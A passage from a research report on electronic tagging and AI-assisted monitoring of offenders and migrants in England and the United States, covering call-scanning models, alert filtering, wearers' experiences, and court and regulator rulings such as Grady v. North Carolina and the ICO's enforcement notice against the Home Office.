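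The model is 74 times better for investigators than picking calls at random, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false. Each false flag means someone has listened to a prisoner's private conversation because software judged it suspicious. The model also processes the other 98,921 calls, most of which no human would have listened to. The people on the other end, often mothers and partners, are not serving sentences and can avoid the scanning only by not talking.

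Calls have one advantage over a stress score because the recording survives. A prisoner accused because of a flag could ask for the call to be played at the hearing. That protects him only if officials tell him about the flag and bring the recording, not just the software's summary.

### Faster data and earlier warnings in England

Probation officers in England have had to ask for tag data by phone or email. According to an evaluation summarised by Russell Webster, this took so long that some officers used the data less than they wanted to. Both officers and people on probation valued being able to confirm where a wearer had been. Some officers looked for changes in a wearer's movements and used them to guide the next conversation.

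The Data Insights tool is meant to give officers direct access. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government said the tool would combine monitoring and "behavioural information" and help staff intervene earlier, with a small pilot from June 2026 and a full roll-out by autumn. Published descriptions present it as a quicker way to see records, with officers still drawing the conclusions. The officers in the evaluation were looking at much the same signal as Oklahoma's pattern detector, but an officer who asks "What takes you to Croydon on Thursdays?" gives the wearer a chance to explain before anyone writes anything down.

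That depends on officers asking people about the data. In October 2026 HM Inspectorate of Probation issued a desk aid that prompts officers to consider whether monitoring information confirms or challenges what a person is telling them, and whether anyone has fixed problems with the equipment. The list is good but has no prompt about how often the equipment is wrong. Officers need at least a rough idea of that to weigh a client's account against the tag's data.

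The prototype that would warn wearers of an apparent breach answers the fifth question better than anything else here, because the wearer would learn of the problem while he could still correct it. The Purdue app gave similar warnings near forbidden areas, but nobody measured whether people turned back. Under the English plan, officials would also get a notice through the Data Insights tool. If corrected breaches stay on the record, a man who hurries home after every warning could still build up a long file.

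Much of the benefit may not require AI, because a short grace period, like the one a supplier allowed in California's 2007 trial, could prevent many of the same alerts. A fair test would switch the warnings on for a random half of wearers and count absences of more than 15 minutes in both groups.

Warning the wearer would be dangerous in another of the ministry's plans, proximity monitoring, which raises an alert when a wearer comes within a set distance of his victim. Clinks, which supports charities working in criminal justice, reports that the government has set aside £5 million to test it. Victims can choose whether to take part. A warning would tell the wearer that his victim was nearby. Without one, he could set off an alert by boarding the same bus as her and not know until an officer called.

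### What AI could improve

Much of the case for AI is that it could filter out the huge number of alerts that nobody needs to see. If 40 tags that share a phone mast lose contact in the same minute, the mast has probably failed. If one tag has lost its signal every night since Serco fitted it, the fault is probably in the tag or the building. Software that compares all the alerts should catch both patterns, which a person reviewing them one at a time can easily miss. Removing these alerts would spare wearers a visit and give staff more time for urgent ones, such as a man outside his former partner's house.

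When software filters alerts, nobody investigates the ones it dismisses, so its mistakes go unnoticed unless one ends in a crime. Staff could address this by checking a random sample of dismissals. Reviewing 20 a day would cover 7,300 in a year, and if one dismissed alert in 200 was a real violation, reviewers would find about 36. That would be enough to estimate how often the filter fails and whether it fails more for one kind of tag or order.

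Software that can only dismiss alerts might miss a real danger, but it can't bring anyone under new suspicion. If it can also escalate, it may create suspicion when no sensor has raised an alert. The evidence on false alerts supports dismiss-only software much better, at least for curfews. For a zone around a victim's home, a person should look at every alert.

AI could also free up time. The National Audit Office found that between 2023 and 2025 almost a third of target probation appointments did not take place because workloads were unmanageable. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports an estimate that Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that takes notes in probation meetings, could save 450,000 staff hours a year. At roughly 1,600 working hours a year each, that equals about 280 full-time staff, or an eighth of the shortage in March 2026. Notes can be wrong too, and a missing "not" in a sentence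 about drinking could affect someone for years. Letting clients read the note before it enters the file would catch many such mistakes.

Saved time leads to more contact only if managers use it that way. Under the reforms that Clinks describes, people in the highest-risk tiers will get the most contact, and those in lower tiers will have fewer routine face-to-face appointments. A low-risk person may deal with the service mostly through an app. That could suit someone with a job and a settled home, but it would be a loss for a lonely man who relied on the monthly conversation.

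Experts whose views the Government Office for Science published thought there was good evidence that apps and chatbots add value when they support the relationship between probation staff and offenders rather than replace it. They met in October 2024 and were referring to tools that encourage people to take responsibility or help them with addiction. The check-in pilot that the ministry announced nearly a year later, which uses face matching and red alerts, is a different kind of tool. *Do We Want a High-Tech Future for the Probation Service?*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, observes that "keeping a close eye" has become a stock phrase in the ministry's talk about probation.

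The Purdue app, with its goals, rewards and video meetings, came closest to what the experts described, but the county's officers could not use the dashboard, so the pilot could not test the relationship between officers and clients. The English check-in pilot could test it at little cost if the ministry recorded how many minutes officers spend with each client before and after the app is introduced, and how many of those minutes they spend explaining failed face matches.

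## Interviews and surveys of people who wear tags

Official records, if anyone keeps them, can show how often curfew alerts or face matches fail. But researchers have to ask wearers how they live when they expect the next alert to send them back to prison, and have heard from very few.

### Whom researchers have asked

Fitzalan Howard (2018), in *The experience of electronic monitoring and implications for practice*, combined earlier interview research for the British government. She found 15 suitable studies and kept the six that were good enough, though she rated their quality as medium. They come from England, Belgium, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and each covers between 21 and 78 wearers. Fitzalan Howard (2020), in *The Experience of Electronic Monitoring and the Implications for Effective Use*, reports that the six publications draw on five pieces of fieldwork. The two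 English papers have the same author, so they probably share a sample. Most participants were men, and all were under curfew without GPS. None was on bail, although nearly half of the people on tags in England and Wales now are.

Between April and October 2025, the charity Nacro surveyed 57 people for *The Better Futures Project Briefing 4*. Nacro had supported all of them, and all had worn a tag in the previous three years, after prison or as part of a community order. Nacro acknowledges that the group is small and may not be typical.

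The UK government's evaluations have reached even fewer wearers. Foster and Youle asked probation officers to pass on invitations to 1,567 people on the domestic abuse scheme. Thirteen completed a survey and nine gave an interview. Nobody knows how many officers passed the invitation on, so wearers may have been more willing to talk than they appear from the low response. The government's evaluation of a project that added tags to existing licences also received only a small number of responses from people on the project, which had produced 506 orders by the end of 2023.

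User Voice, a charity led by people who have been through the justice system, surveyed tag wearers for the October 2026 inspection. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Effective Practice* (2026) includes a video based on that survey to help probation officers learn from wearers' experiences.

### Time out from trouble

Wearers often describe benefits. In the studies that Fitzalan Howard reviewed, people called the tag a "time out" that gave them space to think and kept them away from certain friends and places. A curfew also gives wearers an excuse to turn down invitations from people who are likely to get them arrested. Some people became closer to their families because they were at home more, and some found it easier to get work or training than they would have in prison.

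Several people told Nacro that they wanted a tag because it helped them prove where they had been or resist drink and drugs. One person asked to keep the tag after their licence ended, which the rules didn't allow, and reported going back to crime the next day. Since 2023, Nottinghamshire Police have offered voluntary GPS tags to people in a programme for managing repeat offenders. A prisoner's signature doesn't show the same willingness as volunteering for a tag with nothing to gain in return.

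Most participants in the reviewed studies said they obeyed the rules because they feared prison, and they doubted the tag would change their behaviour once it came off. ADR UK's court records later showed much the same pattern for community orders, which makes their predictions more credible.

### Work, family and pain

| Experience reported to Nacro | Share of those it applied to |
|---|---|
| Tag helped them stay on track or make better decisions | 38% |
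| Tag did not help with this | 36% |
| Tag had problems working properly | 33% |
| Tag and curfew made it harder to get or keep a job | 60% |
| Curfew made family or caring duties harder | 52% |
| Tag not fitted on the day they left prison | 41% |

With so few respondents, the 38 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if they were a random sample. The survey therefore can't show whether a tag helps most of the people who wear one. It is more useful for showing how the problems arise.

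A man whom Nacro calls Marcus got a warehouse job that started at 6 a.m., so he had to leave home at 5, two hours before his curfew ended. His employer confirmed the start date on a Friday afternoon. His probation officer wanted a rota and a letter, but the firm's office had closed for the weekend and Marcus had only a text message. He went to work anyway and was not recalled to prison. Another person lost a contract worth about £10,000 because probation would not move the tag to an address near the job, and was still out of work a year later.

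This matters for crime as well as income. Among people released from prison between July and September 2023, 20.2 percent of those in work six weeks after release reoffended, compared with 36.5 percent of those who were unemployed. Part of that gap must be because people who find work quickly are less likely to reoffend anyway. But the Swedish study of tags suggested that keeping offenders in work was the main reason tags did better than prison, and a curfew that makes someone lose their job removes that advantage.

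Fitzalan Howard found that good family relationships often improved during tagging, while bad ones got worse because the wearer couldn't walk out of an argument. Parents had trouble with childcare and shopping, and children had to cut activities short so that a parent could get home in time. The one study that compared men and women suggested that women received less support and that their bonds with their children could suffer, whereas men were more likely to benefit.

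The charity Women in Prison (2026) collected women's accounts of tags and found that caring duties, past abuse and devices not designed for women's bodies made tagging different for them, though some women welcomed the tag. Holdsworth (2019) interviewed women on tagged curfews and found that their experiences varied with their relationships and way of life. So a rule that treats all women alike would also be wrong for some of them.

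People told Nacro that the strap caused swelling, sores and skin irritation. One got no response from the monitoring service and went to a hospital emergency department to have an alcohol tag cut off because the skin under it was infected. Gaie Delap went back to prison because she had deep vein thrombosis in her leg and the service had no device small enough for her wrist.

Wearers also have to keep the equipment running. People in Foster and Youle's evaluation found charging a burden and asked why the tag had no battery indicator. Staff at the monitoring company said the charging cables broke easily. GPS wearers now get a portable charger as well.

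Monitoring can disrupt people's lives before they are tagged. Nacro says people must stay in from 3 p.m. to midnight every day until the contractor fits the tag, just when they need to buy food and see a doctor or a housing office. Joint inspectors found that about one person in five waited more than two weeks for a tag in the 180 cases they examined, according to EconoTimes. Nearly a third of the prison leavers who told Nacro what time their tag was fitted said it was after 10 p.m.

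### Paying to be monitored

Many Americans also pay for their tags. The American study in Fitzalan Howard's review, by Staples and Decker, covered a house arrest programme in which participants had to pay, hold a job, take drug tests and receive weekly visits from an officer. An electronic device on the telephone line checked that they were at home.

Weisburd, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Prisons*, examined rules instead of interviewing wearers, using 247 policies, contracts and other records from 101 agencies in 44 states and Washington, D.C. Most places charged user fees. With court costs and phone and internet bills, the total could reach $2,800 to $5,000 a year, between a fifth and a third of the roughly $15,000 that someone working full time at the federal minimum wage earns before tax.

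In some places, written rules required people to ask days in advance for permission to leave home, and failing to charge the device could put them back in jail. Such documents are good evidence of what agencies may do to a wearer but not of how often they do it, since an officer may ignore a flat battery that the contract treats as a violation. Interviews show what happened to particular people, but not whether the rules required it.

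### Living with errors

Nacro heard from 18 people whose tags had not worked properly, and about 11 of them said this happened often. One man, Ronnie, said his box recorded him leaving home for 30 seconds at 2:30 a.m. on 56 days in a row. He said that these records were false and that a court gave him a three-year sentence because of them.

This is Ronnie's account, and the court may have had other reasons. Still, the pattern he describes looks much more like an equipment fault than a habit. Few people go outside at the same minute every night for eight weeks, but a box that restarted itself on a timer could easily produce that record. Ronnie had only his own word to dispute the log. He told Nacro that he no longer leaves the house.

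Others changed their habits to suit the equipment. A woman called Lottie lived in an old house with thick walls, and the box kept recording her as out, even at 4 a.m. The monitoring service told her that her duvet might be blocking the signal from the tag on her wrist, so she slept with her arm outside the covers for months. Another person stopped having baths after 7 p.m. because the box couldn't detect the tag in the bathroom.

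A simple model explains why errors should matter for crime too. Let *p₁* be the chance of punishment for someone who breaks the curfew, *p₀* the chance for someone who keeps it, and *S* the size of the punishment. The incentive to keep the curfew is

(*p₁* − *p₀*) × *S*

Suppose someone who regularly breaks curfew has a 50 percent chance of going back to prison during the order, and someone who never does has a 5 percent chance. The incentive to comply is the 45-point difference. If a faulty tag raises the chance to 30 percent for the person who complies, the difference falls to 20 points, and the incentive is less than half what it was, even though the punishment is just as harsh.

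Under the model, wearers may respond to false alerts in two ways. If being extra careful reduces the alerts, they may stay close to the box and give up things that the order allows. If nothing they do seems to help, they may stop trying. Nacro's interviews contain many examples of the first response and few of the second, but people who stopped trying are the most likely to be back in prison, where a survey would probably miss them.

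Lottie could adapt because someone had suggested a cause. Adapting may be harder under an AI supervisor that flags a change in routine or an odd pattern of charging, since the wearer may not know which behaviour to change. The wearer's safest course would then be to do as little as possible. This is an inference from experience with simple tags, and nobody has yet interviewed people living under such a system.

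### Fair treatment and compliance

Fear was stronger in some studies than in others. Fitzalan Howard found constant anxiety about breaches in the research from other countries but not in the English papers. The English participants had curfews of 10 to 12 hours and no probation supervision, while the Canadians had to stay at home for 18 to 20 hours a day. Many of Nacro's respondents, by contrast, had left prison on licence and could be recalled. This suggests that fear depends on the length of the curfew and the penalty for a mistake as well as on the tag.

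Procedural justice means that a process seems fair to the person going through it. This depends mainly on whether they have a say, receive explanations and respect, and see decisions as neutral and officials as trustworthy. Fitzalan Howard cites research on policing and prisons that links fair treatment to greater acceptance of decisions and more law-abiding behaviour. She concludes that clear explanations, reminders and respectful contact could improve compliance with tags.

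Lee's story suggests that people can value being heard even when the answer is no. His daughter lived an hour and a half away by train, so a 7 p.m. curfew ruled out seeing her after school. Probation refused him a later curfew without really giving a reason, while other people got extensions. He still told Nacro that he would have moved even further from home to keep his probation officer, because the officer listened.

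A link between fair treatment and compliance doesn't prove that fairness caused the compliance, because people who keep the rules may get friendlier treatment for keeping them. Evidence from police encounters may also apply poorly to tags, because most of a wearer's daily contact is with a machine. But explaining a refused curfew change takes only a few minutes, so it is worth doing even if the effect is small. More courteous treatment won't help much, though, if the tag's log is wrong and officials still treat it as conclusive.

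### What preferring a tag to prison proves

Wearers in the studies almost unanimously preferred a tag to prison. The Scottish Government's *Electronic Monitoring in Scotland Working Group Report* cites earlier research that found the same preference, along with wearers' accounts of the "pains" of monitoring. Fitzalan Howard notes that some women, especially poor or single mothers with little support, may find prison less stressful than running a household under curfew.

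Some criminologists have tried to measure such preferences by asking prisoners how many months on a tag they would accept to avoid one month in prison. Call the answer *e*, the exchange rate. A person should accept *T* weeks on a tag in place of *P* weeks in prison if

*T* ÷ *e* + *qR* < *P*

where *q* is the chance of going back to prison for a breach and *R* is how many weeks that would last. Suppose *e* is 3 and there is a 20 percent chance of a four-week recall. Six weeks on a tag then feels like 2.8 weeks in prison, and anyone facing six weeks inside should take it. A six-month tag in place of the same six weeks would feel like nearly 9.5 weeks, and the same person should refuse. This fits the refusals in Oregon, where intensive supervision would have outlasted prison.

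A prisoner who finds the tag almost as bad as prison will sign for early release as readily as one who hardly notices it. Exchange-rate surveys are more informative than a signature because they can distinguish between these two people. But the questions are hypothetical, and a prisoner who has never worn a tag has to guess what it's like. An average rate could also mislead a judge about a single mother whose own rate is below 1.

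Fitzalan Howard warns that because wearers are willing to put up with a tag, officials may underestimate the difficulties it causes and spend too little on helping people cope.

### The people missing from the interviews

When recruiting, Foster and Youle invited only people who had not been recalled to prison, which can leave out many wearers. In the GPS scheme for people released after theft, burglary or robbery, more than 60 percent were recalled.

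Suppose, as an invented example, that officials recall 300 of 1,000 wearers to prison. Half of the 300 had a serious equipment fault, compared with a fifth of the other 700. In all, 290 people, or 29 percent, had a fault, but researchers who interviewed only those still at home would find 20 percent. They would also miss nearly everyone whose fault had led to prison. Interviewing recalled people could bias the results the other way, because those who broke the rules deliberately might be more negative about the tag or blame the equipment.

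Some studies use samples that overrepresent people who were harmed. Public Law Project (2022) published research on GPS tags in immigration cases that relied on clinicians' assessments written as medical evidence for legal purposes. People usually need such an assessment because something has gone wrong, so the assessments can document injuries carefully but can't show how common they are.

Testimony is the only evidence for some effects of monitoring. A study of reoffending would count Ronnie, who stayed indoors, Lottie, who lost sleep, and Lee, who missed his daughter, as successes, provided they committed no crime. A single reliable account is enough to show that something can happen, and can help researchers decide what to count next. For example, they could compare how often wearers leave home during permitted hours before and after a false alert.

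Recalled people should be easy to find because the prison service knows where they are. Researchers could interview a random sample of 200 and check each account against the alert log. They could then estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share who blame an equipment fault, and find out how many of those people had a chance to dispute the alert before going back to prison.

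## What courts and regulators have said about monitoring without free consent

When someone has signed an agreement to wear an electronic tag to stay out of custody, a court can hold them to the agreement, or it can disregard it and require the authority to justify the tag. American courts disagree about which is right. In Britain the issue has come up mainly over migrants, and in those cases the Home Office did not rely on consent.

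### Tracking for life after the sentence ends

North Carolina courts convicted Torrey Grady of a sexual offence in 1997 and of taking indecent liberties with a child in 2006. After he had served his sentence, a judge ordered him to wear a GPS tag for life. Grady argued that this was an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The state's courts held that no search had taken place, because the programme was civil, not criminal.

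In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court threw out that decision. According to the summary in UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the Court held that a state conducts a search when it attaches a device to someone's body, without consent, to track their movements. The Court pointed out that a building inspector who enters a home to check safety rules also conducts a search, even though the rules are civil.

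The ruling did not settle whether the monitoring was constitutional, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. The justices sent the case back for the state's courts to decide whether this search was reasonable. Those courts had to weigh the intrusion against what the state gained from it, so evidence about whether tags work became legally relevant.

In 2019 North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that the state could not track people like Grady for life if they were no longer under supervision and qualified for tracking only because of a repeat conviction. The state had offered no evidence that the programme prevented or solved sex crimes. Two years later, in *State v. Hilton*, the same court upheld tracking for people convicted of aggravated offences. It accepted that tracking deters reoffending and held that prosecutors need not prove this in each case. Research only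 modestly supports the deterrence claim, since the pooled result for sex offenders rests on three studies.

US courts have split on lifetime tracking of people who have finished their sentences. Georgia's Supreme Court struck it down in *Park v. State* (2019), but a federal appeals court had upheld a similar Wisconsin law in *Belleau v. Wall* (2016). Judge Richard Posner reasoned in *Belleau* that a tag restricts a person less than prison or civil commitment does. That is true, but Michael Belleau had finished his sentence and been released from civil commitment, so without the tag he would have been free. Almost any monitoring looks mild compared with prison, so a court's choice of comparison can decide the case.

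### What a signature gives up

Grady had not agreed to wear his tag, but most people tagged in the United States are on bail, probation or parole and have signed a list of conditions. If signing counts as consent, the ruling in Grady's case gives them little protection.

California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Bravo* (1987) that a probationer who accepts a search condition gives up the right to object in return for avoiding prison. The highest court in Massachusetts held the opposite in *Commonwealth v. LaFrance* (1988), because the threat of prison makes it hard to call consent voluntary. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Scott* (2006), a case about a man on bail, that agreeing to a condition doesn't make an unreasonable search reasonable. The US Supreme Court upheld searches of people on probation in 2001 and on parole in 2006 because they can expect less privacy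 than other people, without deciding whether they had consented.

Kate Weisburd, the lead researcher on *Electronic Prisons*, argues against waiver in *Sentenced to Surveillance* (2020). She argues that a signature given under threat of prison is not voluntary, and that the reduced privacy of people under supervision does not justify unlimited electronic searches. People also can't knowingly agree to a search whose extent they don't understand. Someone who signs for a curfew tag probably doesn't expect police to be able to search its data years later.

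Defenders of waiver reply that a state entitled to imprison someone must be entitled to offer something milder, and that a judge who can't rely on the conditions may choose jail instead. The risk of more jail is real, but courts that reject waiver can still allow tagging if the authority shows that the search is reasonable. That should be fairly easy when the tag replaces jail, and harder when the person would otherwise have gone home without one. The burden would therefore fall mainly on net-widening, which seems right.

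### The Home Office pilot

In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot that put GPS tags on asylum seekers who had arrived by what it called unnecessary and dangerous routes, such as small boats. The pilot could include up to 600 people, with another 600 as a control group. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

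The Home Office's legal basis for collecting the data was that it needed them to carry out its public functions. Consent would have been a weak basis because data-protection law requires it to be freely given. The ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024) also quotes the regulator's guidance that an imbalance of power can make people vulnerable if they expect to suffer for objecting. Whether the tracking was lawful therefore depended on whether it was necessary and proportionate.

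Under the ICO's necessity test, an organisation should ask whether its plan will help achieve its purpose, and whether there is another reasonable way to get the same result. The Home Office wrote that detention was the only other option it had found for controlling absconding, but it did not list the alternatives it had considered or explain why it rejected them.

Its guidance also told staff, in effect, to tag people by default. There were four standard exemptions:

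- people under 18
- people on a supervision order after detention under the Mental Health Act
- women at least 18 weeks pregnant or within three months of giving birth
- people living in Scotland or Northern Ireland

A senior official could override even these. Staff could also decide against a tag because it was impractical or would breach human rights, but the guidance's only example of impracticality was a home with a poor GPS signal and no electricity. Officers needed a more senior colleague's approval to spare someone for a reason not on the list. The Home Office replied that the list was not exhaustive and that staff had to consider each person's circumstances. The ICO accepted that this might have been the intention, but found that the written guidance indicated otherwise.

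The Home Office's own figures give reason to doubt that it needed all the data it collected. Staff looked at location trails 62 times for the purposes of the pilot, 56 times after the system reported a damaged strap and six times over lesser breaches such as flat batteries. If the pilot reached its limit of 600 people, staff looked at the trails of no more than about one in ten, yet the tags recorded everyone continuously. A system that deleted each trail after a few days unless an alert came in would have met most of these requests. It would have been less useful for finding patterns of movement over months, but that was not the pilot's stated purpose.

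The pilot was also an experiment, and the Home Office described the choice of who got a tag as effectively random. The ICO objected that this did not explain why tracking any particular person was necessary. But without something close to random assignment, researchers cannot find out whether tags reduce absconding, and without knowing that, it is hard to show that tags are necessary. Officials could make an individual case for tagging each person, then randomly choose some of those people to go without. Every wearer would have been tagged for a reason, and researchers would still have a fair comparison. The pilot's comparison was less fair because its control group included people whom officials had assessed and decided not to tag.

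### What the wearers were told

The Home Office divided its privacy information among three documents, and one of them named the wrong department as responsible for the data. According to one notice, staff would look at location trails only in "very exceptional circumstances", which it did not explain. The notice used four different terms for location data without making clear whether they meant the same thing. It also suggested that the pilot might help the department process applications "quicker", which could have led people to think wearing a tag would speed up their own asylum claim.

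Staff also explained the scheme in person, which may well have helped people who read little English. But the Home Office had no detailed account of what staff were supposed to tell them, so the ICO could not count it as evidence of proper notice. Nobody seems to have tested whether the wearers understood how officials would use their data, for example by asking 50 of them who could see where they went, when, and for how long. Better notice would still not have allowed them to refuse monitoring.

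The commissioner also formally warned that tagging people on the same basis in future would break the law (ICO, 2024). The pilot had ended in December 2023, more than two months before the warning and about 16 months after the complaint. The commissioner gave the Home Office 28 days to rewrite its documents, but did not fine it or order it to delete the data. The Home Office rejected the decision, according to *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* (Trendall, 2024).

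Privacy International then used freedom-of-information requests to see what had changed. Its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* describes some improvement. Staff who want data from the pilot must now justify the request and specify a period, usually up to two weeks. The Home Office also now admits that a trail might reveal sensitive facts, such as someone's religion. But the June 2025 policy covering everyone on immigration bail still allows access to full trails. This is a campaign group's account, and it may miss some safeguards because the Home Office redacted parts of the documents.

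The Home Office keeps pilot data for six years in most cases, and wearers have no process for requesting earlier deletion. Privacy International objects to this, although the ICO accepted that six years could be appropriate if the department justified it. One reason for keeping the data is to allow time for complaints and legal claims, and a wearer may need the record to prove that a tag was faulty. Restricting who can open old trails would protect wearers better than deleting everything quickly.

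### A warning from the House of Lords

In 2025 a House of Lords committee warned ministers that their plan to double the number of people electronically monitored, to around 48,000, lacked a clear strategy, sufficient evidence and adequate resources, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Probation "being set up to fail" by government electronic monitoring plans*. The Centre's director had given evidence to the committee. The committee called for long-term studies of reoffending and a strategy covering the responsible use of GPS and AI, and asked the Ministry of Justice to investigate why Black people are almost twice as likely as white people to be monitored.

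Privacy International reports that the committee was not convinced immigration bail should involve tags at all, and asked the Home Office to review whether this use is proportionate. Ministers replied in January 2026. By then Parliament had passed the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act, which Privacy International expects to make tagging of migrants more routine. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Investigation into electronic monitoring* lists a further hearing on 10 November 2026, with leaders of the probation union Napo and the chief inspector of probation.

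### New uses for old location data

Location data can easily be searched again for a purpose nobody mentioned when the tag was fitted. In England and Wales, crime mapping is at least an openly stated purpose of the scheme for people released after theft, burglary or robbery. The Home Office pilot was supposed to test whether tags kept asylum seekers in contact, but its guidance let law enforcement agencies request their location data. In April 2024, after the ICO's decision, the Home Office also began allowing staff to use the data to build an "intelligence picture" of possible immigration offences.

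Privacy International found no mention of this use in the privacy notice that the department issued five months later. The Home Office says that data passed to its intelligence staff would be anonymous. But a location trail that returns to the same address every night is hard to anonymise, because the address identifies the wearer almost as well as a name.

In the United States, the highest court of Massachusetts has ruled both ways on whether police may use tag data to investigate other crimes. In *Commonwealth v. Johnson* (2019), police checked a probationer's past movements against unsolved break-ins. The court allowed this because his record had justified the tag and officers had looked only at times and places connected with suspected crimes. In *Commonwealth v. Norman* (2020), the tag was a condition of bail, and police used its data to link the wearer to a robbery. The court excluded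 the data because bail conditions in Massachusetts may not serve simply to investigate future crimes. Whether police there may reuse tag data therefore depends largely on whether the original monitoring was justified.

Neither ruling removes the risk of coincidence, which grows with each crime that police check. Suppose an innocent wearer has a 0.5 percent chance of having been near any given burglary when it happened. If police compare his trail with 200 burglaries, the chance of at least one match is

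1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The 0.5 percent is invented, and the real figure would vary a lot with where he lives. Still, a match from a long search is much weaker evidence than a match with the one crime police already suspected him of, and a jury should know how many comparisons the police made.

### Rules that reach AI

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, banning a few uses and placing duties on those who make or deploy "high-risk" systems. Its definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so the definition covers prisons and probation as well as police.

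| Use | Treatment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Scoring the risk of reoffending when profiling is not the only basis | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing the risk that a migrant poses | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data, outside work and education | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
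| Alerts that follow a fixed rule written by people | Probably not AI under the Act | Not covered |

A score built mainly on charges and jail stays, as Philadelphia's was, would probably fall outside the ban and count as high-risk instead. The Act also bans inferring emotions at work and in schools, but it doesn't ban inferring the emotions of people on probation, who are much less able to refuse than office workers are.

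The 2027 dates come from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that they postponed the high-risk rules, including those for certain law enforcement uses, from 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists migration, asylum and border control among the areas affected. The EU published the final text nine days before the original deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

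The amendments delay chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include the duty of human oversight. When this duty applies, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Until then, an AI supervisor in an EU country is subject to the bans and general data-protection law, but not these duties. The Act doesn't govern British or American authorities using their own systems at home.

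The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries including Britain, has issued recommendations that are broader but not binding. In a 2014 recommendation on electronic monitoring, it asked governments to keep tags proportionate to the offence, review them regularly, and let a court make or review the decision to impose one. It also asked them to take special care to avoid net-widening before trial and to have laws governing how agencies share the data. In 2024 it asked prison and probation services to use AI only where strictly necessary, to use it to support staff rather than replace them, and to give people a way to have a human review decisions. No study appears to show whether countries that follow the 2014 recommendation monitor fewer people or treat them better. England's compulsory trail monitoring for some prison leavers fits poorly with that recommendation's emphasis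 on individual circumstances.

### Time limits and reviews

Home Office policy required officials to review each migrant's tag every three months. In *ADL & Others* (2024), a case brought by four tagged people, the High Court found that officials had failed to carry out these reviews, engage properly with the wearers' circumstances or respond to their representations, according to BID's *High Court finds widespread unlawfulness in Government's electronic tagging regime*. BID, a charity for people in immigration detention, had supplied evidence for the claimants. EIN's *High Court finds Home Office's electronic monitoring of migrants on immigration bail* (2024) more cautiously describes the tagging as unlawful in several respects.

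A review protects the wearer only if someone carries it out, and an overworked official has good reason to postpone it. A better rule would end the monitoring on the review date unless an official renewed it with written reasons, so that any delay would benefit the wearer. The closest test of this rule is the 60-day review in Illinois, which has had mixed results. Fixed end dates can also fail, as England's expired orders showed, because they depend on the supplier's database recording that the order has ended.

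### Human decisions

Human officials decided on every tag in the Home Office pilot, but their guidance made tagging the easy choice. Software can have the same effect by recommending something that takes effort to reject. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for this oversight and concluded that people generally can't provide it as expected, because they tend to defer to bad advice and override good advice. American parole officers seemed to improve on a risk score when they overrode it, but they were tightening control rather than correcting errors that harmed the person.

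In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about two automated tools used by the British Home Office, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. It believes the tools contribute to decisions about detention, removal and GPS tags without enough safeguards. Privacy International was still waiting for the ICO's decision when it published its analysis.

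An authority could measure human oversight by planting, say, 100 wrong recommendations among real ones and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught 30, their true detection rate would probably be between about 21 and 39 percent, which is too low for human review to count as a safeguard. The test would cost little, but no one seems to have run it on tagging decisions.

### Appeals

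Going to court has worked for some wearers, but slowly. Doughty Street Chambers' *Upper Tribunal gives judgment in first challenge to Home Office policy* recounts that Mark Nelson, who was facing deportation, had worn a GPS tag for 18 months when a tribunal heard his case in November 2023, and that the Home Office had never found him in breach of his bail. According to Privacy International's *GPS tagging of migrants UNLAWFUL, UK authority finds after PI complaint*, his tag had not worked for months, and the department argued that it could lawfully make him wear a broken one. The tribunal gave judgment in March 2024. Privacy International's *Two court judgments, one regulatory decision* describes that judgment, *ADL* and the ICO's decision as three serious blows to the policy.

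These two cases concerned five people, while 4,360 migrants were on GPS tags in December 2023. Others may have settled or had their tags removed after complaining. The rulings evidently did not end the practice. The government was monitoring nearly as many people on immigration bail in September 2026, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same devices.

A lawsuit is also no help to someone disputing a single false alert, because the police or probation service will have acted long before a judge can hear the case. For minor breaches, the ICO suggested contacting the person before asking for their location trail. A phone call would let the wearer explain a flat battery or a hospital visit at once, and would create a record that officials could use to count how often wearers turned out to be right.
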